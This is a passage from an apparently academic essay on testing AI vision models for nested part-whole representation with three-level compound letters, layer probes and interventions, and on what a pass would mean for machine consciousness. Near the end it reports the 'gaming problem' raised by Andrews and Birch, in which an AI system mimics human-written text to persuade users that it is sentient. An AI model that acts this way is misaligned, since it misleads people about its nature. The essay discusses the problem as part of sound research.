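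Six open models that answer in text also showed interference, but its size depended on how the question was worded. Qwen2-VL named the ink correctly on 60 percent of conflicting images when asked for the ink color, and on 31 percent when also told to ignore the word. Across these and nine other wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 percent, so a test with a single prompt could make a model look either nearly immune to interference or highly susceptible to it.

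Accuracy can replace reaction time to measure whether one feature influences the response to another, and in which direction. It is less sensitive, because a model may resolve a conflict between features without making any errors. Accuracy also cannot show which feature the model processed first. For example, CLIP may favor words only because its training captions often repeat the text in a picture.

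A word and its ink color are not a whole and its part, so the Stroop results are not direct evidence about nesting. None of these studies used compound letters. An experimenter could show a model Navon's neutral, matching and conflicting figures and repeat the test with many prompts. Unusual letters and layouts would be better, because a model may have learned from psychology texts that a large H made of small S's is an example of global precedence.

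### The layer at which information becomes readable

A network's layers run in a fixed order, so they are the closest thing to a sequence of moments within a single pass. An experimenter could train two linear probes at each layer, one to identify the large letter and one to identify the small letters. If the large-letter probe first succeeded at layer 4 and the small-letter probe only at layer 8, the global level would have become readable first.

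However, the order may depend on how the network divides the image. If each small letter fits inside one patch, the information needed to identify it is already in one place at the first layer. The large letter covers many patches, so the network has to combine them before a simple probe can read its shape. A local advantage would then result from patch size. The experimenter could test this by varying the letters' size, as researchers did with Navon's figures.

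A layer can also contain readable information that doesn't affect the model's answer. Budny and colleagues cite evidence that vision encoders contain enough information to solve some tasks that the complete vision-language models fail. A probe on the encoder would pass these tasks even though the model answers them wrongly.

Teker and colleagues tested whether CLIP uses the information it encodes by editing its final representation of an image, much as Arnold and Gröbner edited BEiT. Changing the representation along directions related to the word reliably shifted CLIP's preferences, but changing it along directions related to the ink color had much less effect. This is evidence that CLIP uses the information, but the test covered only the last stage and doesn't show the order of processing.

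Layer order can stand in for the sequence of processing in one pass, but not for its duration, and it has no obvious counterpart to the signals that return from later to earlier areas of the brain. Outsiders can also use it only when they can inspect the network. With GPT-5.5, for example, they can count the tokens it writes but cannot train probes on its layers.

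## Which findings an artificial system would need to reproduce

Probing a network layer by layer could show whether it identifies a large letter before or after the small ones. That result would bear on the nested-holism requirement only if nested experience needs a particular order. A similar question arises for every other effect measured in people. A machine that reproduced them all would closely resemble a human observer, but many of the effects may have little to do with nested wholes.

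### Three questions for each finding

We can sort the findings by asking whether all relevant groups of people show the effect, whether it tests one of the four marks of nesting, and whether a system without nested representation could produce it. A group is relevant if we have no reason to think its members' experience lacks nested wholes. This includes the Himba and people with dyslexia, but may not include people with integrative agnosia, because their trouble combining parts may itself be a loss of nesting.

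A machine should not have to show an effect that a relevant group lacks, because nested experience does not depend on that effect. An effect that tests none of the marks is irrelevant, however universal it is. But an effect that simpler systems also produce may still be necessary, just as a bicycle needs wheels even though carts have them too. Reproducing such an effect is weaker evidence that a machine has nested experience, but failing to reproduce it may still count against the machine.

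A system fails the nested-holism requirement if it lacks a finding that the table marks as required. A supporting finding adds to the evidence, but a nested system could lack it. A dispensable finding should not affect the verdict.

| Finding | Do all relevant groups show it? | Mark tested | Possible without nesting? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning a part to the right whole | Not compared | Enclosed levels | Yes, by shortcuts such as distance | Required |
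| Perceiving a part differently in different wholes | Apparently, with faces | Mutual dependence | Yes | Required |
| Influence in both directions between part and whole | Not compared | Mutual dependence | Yes | Required |
| Access to parts after the whole has formed | Apparently | Preserved parts | Yes | Required |
| Reorganization after a local change | Hardly tested in anyone | Reorganization | Yes | Required once measured in people |
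| Human strength of grouping by proximity | Not compared | Enclosed levels, in part | Yes | Supporting |
| Müller-Lyer illusion | Disputed | Mutual dependence | Yes | Supporting |
| Recognition that depends on arrangement | Not compared | Mutual dependence, in part | Yes | Supporting |
| Global advantage | No | None | Yes | Dispensable |
| Interference only from the global level | No | Mutual dependence, in part | Yes | Dispensable |
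| Preference for large shapes | No | None | Yes | Dispensable |
| Rapid grasp of scene gist | Not compared | None | Yes | Dispensable |

Simpler systems could produce each of these effects, so no single result would be enough to pass. Comparisons between groups are also limited, so the placement of some findings in the table is based more on what nesting means than on evidence that everyone shows the effect. If a study found people with apparently normal experience who did not show one of the required effects, that effect should move down the table.

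### The case for the required findings

When two cups sit side by side, each handle belongs to a particular cup. A system that registered only "handle, handle, cup, cup" would list the contents without representing any of them as part of another. Assigning parts to wholes therefore comes first in the table, although most experiments on people never tested it directly.

The next requirement is that some wholes change how the system represents their parts. If it represented a curve of china in exactly the same way on a cup and on a bare table, it would be hard to see what the cup added. These need not be the wholes that students in California see, since people in different places can see different wholes in the same display. Configural superiority would count only if the system could also use the separate lines.

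An artificial system would need to show that parts and wholes influence each other. Any network that recognizes wolves partly by their ears shows the influence of part on whole. The influence of whole on part is harder for a network that works in a single pass, because its early layers finish before any layer has identified the wolf. Later layers could still represent the ear again, this time as a wolf's ear, so an experimenter should follow the representation of the part through the layers instead of measuring it only where it first appears.

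Requiring influence in both directions goes somewhat beyond the human evidence. The best example is the zebra in the living room, and the comparisons between cultures did not include such pictures. But a system with influence in only one direction could be just labeling a scene or adding up clues, neither of which is mutual dependence.

Access to parts is the easiest of the required findings to reproduce. Access was imperfect or slow when the Himba matched figures by a single level, or when Kimchi's participants sorted figures by their lines. A machine should therefore only have to identify parts within a figure reliably better than chance, even if it identifies them less well than when they are shown alone.

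Reorganization is the hardest to place. Metzinger writes that local changes can bring about global transitions "if necessary", which describes a capacity, not something that happens with every change. The human experiments provide little evidence about when it happens. In the experiments with triangles and with replaced anchor objects, no one reported how the unchanged parts now looked. It would be unfair to require a machine to reproduce a result that nobody has established in people, so experimenters should first measure how people regroup the unchanged parts and then require something similar of the machine.

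### Why the global level need not come first

A test that required systems to process the global level before the local one would wrongly exclude the volunteers who lost their global advantage when Yovel and colleagues redrew the letters, and would wrongly admit the two-channel device.

The order of awareness is a fact about how a conscious percept develops, and the finished percept could have the same levels if it developed in the opposite order. Someone who accepts reverse hierarchy theory might still argue that this order matters, even if the order of processing does not. In a network, patch size would also affect the order.

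The supporting findings are informative, but they include details of human vision that nesting does not require. For example, if distance affected a machine's grouping of dots only half as much as it affects people's, the machine could still represent dots within strips within a lattice. A system that measured the central line of a Müller-Lyer figure correctly could still represent the line and its wings as parts of one figure. Its failure to show the illusion would be a reason to look for dependence elsewhere.

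### An illustration with three levels of letters

Ordinary compound letters have only two levels, so nothing in them is both a part and a whole. Adding a third level would fix this, with small letters forming medium letters that form one large letter. The scores in the following example are predictions for idealized systems.

We can draw an H, a U, an S and an E with eleven elements each on a grid three columns wide and five rows high. The H fills the two outer columns and the center. Moving the central element to the bottom row makes a U. The S fills the top, middle and bottom rows, with one element on the left between the upper two and one on the right between the lower two. Moving that right-hand element to the left side makes an E. If we build a large letter from medium letters, and each medium letter from small ones, every figure has 11 medium letters and 121 small ones, so a system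 cannot identify a letter by counting its elements. If all letters at the same level are identical, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible figures.

Consider four systems that try to name the letter at each level:

- A local-texture detector examines one small region at a time and recognizes the small letters in it.
- A reader of the large shape blurs the image until only the large letter is left.
- Three independent classifiers each name the letters at one level, and exchange no information.
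- A nested system represents the small letters as parts of medium letters, and the medium letters as parts of the large one.

With four possible letters, guessing gives 25 percent.

| System | Small letters | Medium letters | Large letter | Swapped pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-texture detector | 100% | 25% | 25% | At most 25% |
| Reader of the large shape | 25% | 25% | 100% | At most 25% |
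| Three independent classifiers | 100% | 100% | 100% | At most 25% |
| Nested system | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy at each level identifies the texture detector and the reader of the large shape, but it cannot distinguish the three classifiers from the nested system. There are 192 questions, one for each level of each figure. Two systems that answer them all correctly give the same answers, so any score based on those answers will be the same for both, and using more figures would not help.

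The last column comes from a different question, about which small letters form which medium letter. One example uses a large H made of ten medium S's and one medium H. In one version, the medium H consists of small U's and all the S's consist of small E's. In the other, one of the S's consists of U's, and the medium H and the other nine S's consist of E's. The experimenter asks whether the medium letter made of U's is an H or an S. The correct answer is H for the first version and S for the second, and a system solves the pair only if it gets both right.

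The three classifiers have no basis for an answer, because they find the same letters in both versions: one large H, ten medium S's, one medium H, 11 small U's and 110 small E's. If they answer "H" with probability *p* whichever version they see, they solve the pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25 percent. The nested system can solve every pair, because it represents what each medium letter consists of.

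These pairs test only the link between the lower two levels. To test the link to the large letter, the experimenter could ask whether the odd medium letter forms the crossbar of the large H or belongs to one of its uprights. Asking this also partly addresses Kimchi's objection that small letters are not parts of a large one, because the uprights and crossbar are parts of the large H.

Classifiers that reported locations would do better. If one found U's in the top left corner and another found the medium H there, a simple program could infer that the U's form the H. Such a system would represent enclosure at least when someone asked about it, but perhaps only then. The inference would be less reliable for overlapping letters, because if a medium H crosses a medium S, some of the U's lie within the outlines of both but belong to only one.

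### Interference between answers

Testing for interference could distinguish the three classifiers from the nested system only if the classifiers exchange no information and have separate outputs. A conflicting medium letter should then not affect how the three-classifier system names the small ones.

Suppose there are two possible answers, H and S, and the classifiers feed a shared response stage. The relevant level has a weight of 1 and each of the other two has a weight of 0.3. When all three levels agree, the evidence for the correct answer is 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. When both irrelevant levels conflict with the relevant one, it is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the response stage adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the system makes errors on fewer than 0.1 percent of agreeing figures but about 21 percent of conflicting ones.

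Every classifier in this example identifies its own letter perfectly. The interference comes entirely from competition between answers, and because the weights are the same for every level, each level interferes with the others. Even two-way interference is therefore weak evidence that parts and wholes depend on each other.

Assigning two letters to each answer would reveal some of the competition between answers. For example, H and S could require one answer, and U and E the other. The question could then be about a small H inside a medium H, S or E. The S and the E are equally similar to the H, since each shares nine of its eleven positions. If only the medium E causes errors, competition between answers can explain them. If the medium S also causes more errors than the medium H, something else must be involved, which could be competition between the names of the letters.

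A better test would avoid naming. The experimenter could tilt one small letter slightly and ask which one differs from its neighbors. No letter at any level would suggest the answer, just as the added right angle did not in the configural superiority experiment. If accuracy changed with the medium letter while the neighboring small letters stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the whole affects the perception of its parts.

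### Controls for a machine test

A model's training data may include descriptions of compound letters, so the figures should be new. Invented shapes would be better than letters, provided the experimenter first checked that the system could tell them apart. Biscione and colleagues provide software that can vary the size, background and line color of test images, and their collection includes unfamiliar blobs filled with texture. The drawing style should also vary, because networks tested on whether two objects are the same often do poorly when the test images look different from the training images, for instance when they are trained on filled polygons and tested on open squares. People can do this task in all ten of the collection's styles without training. A system that learned to solve swapped pairs in one style should therefore have to solve them in another.

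The figures also need matched local content, as in the swapped pairs, where both versions contain the same number of each letter. Without such matching, a network can agree with human data for the wrong reason. Biscione and colleagues report that Malhotra and Bowers found this problem in Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with brain recordings. The networks' success in predicting activity in two visual areas came largely from the pictures' backgrounds, not the objects. Biscione and colleagues ask instead for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false.

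Resolution could make such a test unfair in the opposite direction. A large letter on this grid is 25 small letters high, so in an image 224 pixels high, each small letter would be less than 9 pixels tall. A system that failed might be unable to see the small letters, so any system tested should first have to name a single letter of that size.

The answers should not depend on verbal knowledge either. A system could choose which of two new figures has the same composition as a sample, or mark all the elements that belong with a given one. For an encoder that produces no text, the experimenter could instead measure which figures it represents as more alike. The collection by Biscione and colleagues includes suitable images of objects made of two joined parts, split either at the joint, which looks natural to people, or somewhere else. A system that represented the parts should treat the natural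 break as the smaller change. Infants, monkeys and people who speak different languages could do versions of the same test, which would also help fill the gaps in the table of findings.

Behavioral tests alone will probably not rule out every shortcut, so the experimenter should also intervene on the system's internal representations. Suppose a probe finds the component that represents the medium H. In a nested system, suppressing that component should leave the system able to name the U's but unable to say which letter they form. Changing the component to represent an S should make the system say that they form an S. In the system with three classifiers, the same edits would change the name of the medium letter and nothing else. The experimenter should also make a random edit of the same size, because damaging any component might disrupt a difficult judgment.

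Changing the picture could test reorganization. Moving one medium letter turns the large H into a large U, but an independent classifier would also detect this change. How the system represents the ten letters that did not move is more informative. In the H, the bottom left letter is the free end of an upright, while in the U it is a corner where the upright meets the base. A probe could test whether the system's representation of that letter changes accordingly. People could view the same two figures and say which letters belong to the same stroke, which would supply the missing human comparison.

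### What a pass would mean for consciousness

Metzinger analyzes his constraints on conscious representation at four levels: phenomenological (experience from the first-person perspective), representational (the contents of experience), functional (causal roles and computation), and neurobiological (the brain processes that might correspond to experience). Behavioral tests cover part of the functional level, and interventions would extend them to the representational level. Neither provides a first-person description of what it is like to be the system.

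A pass would also cover only one of Metzinger's constraints. He requires that many capacities be able to draw on a conscious content, and a system that could use the medium H only to answer one kind of question would not meet that requirement. His account of a conscious world also requires a single unified representation, and a system could represent a hierarchy in several separate stores without having one.

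Metzinger expects integration at the neurobiological level to work selectively at several scales. He suggests that the brain might do this by linking subsets of signals in different frequency bands at the same time. A transformer has no such bands. Their absence counts against a transformer being conscious only if consciousness requires the biological process itself, rather than the function that the links perform.

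In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) adopt as a working hypothesis computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They derive fourteen indicator properties from scientific theories and from proposals about agency and embodiment, and assess AI systems by how they work. One indicator, drawn from Lamme's recurrent processing theory, is that a system's input modules generate "organised, integrated perceptual representations". It covers separating figure from ground and representing objects in spatial relations. This is close to nesting, but a system could locate a cup on a table without representing the handle as part of the cup.

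Recurrent processing theory also supplies an indicator that behavioral tests can't establish. Butlin and colleagues call a network algorithmically recurrent if it applies the same operations repeatedly, even if it does this through successive layers that share weights rather than physical feedback loops. A network whose layers all perform different operations would lack this property, however well it solved the swapped pairs. Examining the architecture and testing behavior therefore complement each other, since knowing that a network is recurrent doesn't tell us whether it links parts to wholes.

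According to Butlin and colleagues, our confidence that a system is conscious should depend on how similar its processes are to those a theory describes, how much we trust the theory, and how much we trust functionalism. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks functionalism is 50 percent likely, the theory is 30 percent likely if functionalism is true, and the system is 40 percent likely to meet the theory's conditions. Multiplying these gives 6 percent. If passing a test raised the last figure to 80 percent, the result would double to 12 percent, even though the test provided no support for the theory or functionalism.

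The 2023 assessment found that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness. Its successor, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), presents the indicators as informing degrees of confidence, not as a decisive checklist. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the 2025 paper also argues that the method can accommodate theories other than computational functionalism.

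Butlin and colleagues distrust behavioral tests because developers can train a system to imitate people even if it works very differently. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. In an essay excerpted by YFile (2023), a York University news site, they write that a system without sentience can use human-generated data to mimic behavior likely to persuade people that it is sentient. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone. They also say, as quoted by LSE (2023), that convincing users it is sentient could serve many objectives such a system might have.

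This objection is strong against a model that describes its experience of a large H made of small S's, because people have written such descriptions. It is weaker against the swapped pairs, because no text contains the answers for newly generated figures and few users would take an H made of U's as a sign of feeling. Training an encoder only on images, without labels or captions, would further reduce the opportunity to imitate. But even if imitation were ruled out, a system might represent nested wholes without being conscious of them, as may happen when people view a masked display.

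A functionalist can reply that the gaming problem concerns behavior, while the interventions test organization. If a system has the organization that makes human experience nested, then calling it an imitation because it runs on silicon assumes the point in dispute. Butlin and colleagues cite a supporting argument by David Chalmers. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced a person's neurons with artificial parts that performed the same functions. The person's behavior would stay the same, so any radical change in experience would have to happen without the person ever showing signs of noticing, which Chalmers finds implausible. Andrews and Birch also deny that a change of material alone would justify withholding precautions, but they worry that language models do not have the same organization as a brain.

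The reply therefore depends on how much of the brain's organization a system shares. A network that passed these tests would share only a few of the brain's functions, whereas Chalmers's artificial neurons preserve all of them. Birch has objected on similar grounds to applying theories of human consciousness to animals. Evidence from people may show that a process is sufficient for consciousness in a human brain, but not how far we can relax its conditions before it stops being sufficient. Likewise, we cannot learn from human experiments whether nesting three linked levels of letters is enough for consciousness, or whether the system also needs a body, memories and a room to look at.

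Passing would count for even less under other theories of consciousness. According to *Consciousness and AI* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, biological naturalism holds that consciousness requires a living substrate, while integrated information theory ties it to properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological. A biological naturalist could accept every result of the letter test, including the interventions, and conclude only that a machine without experience can organize an image into nested wholes.
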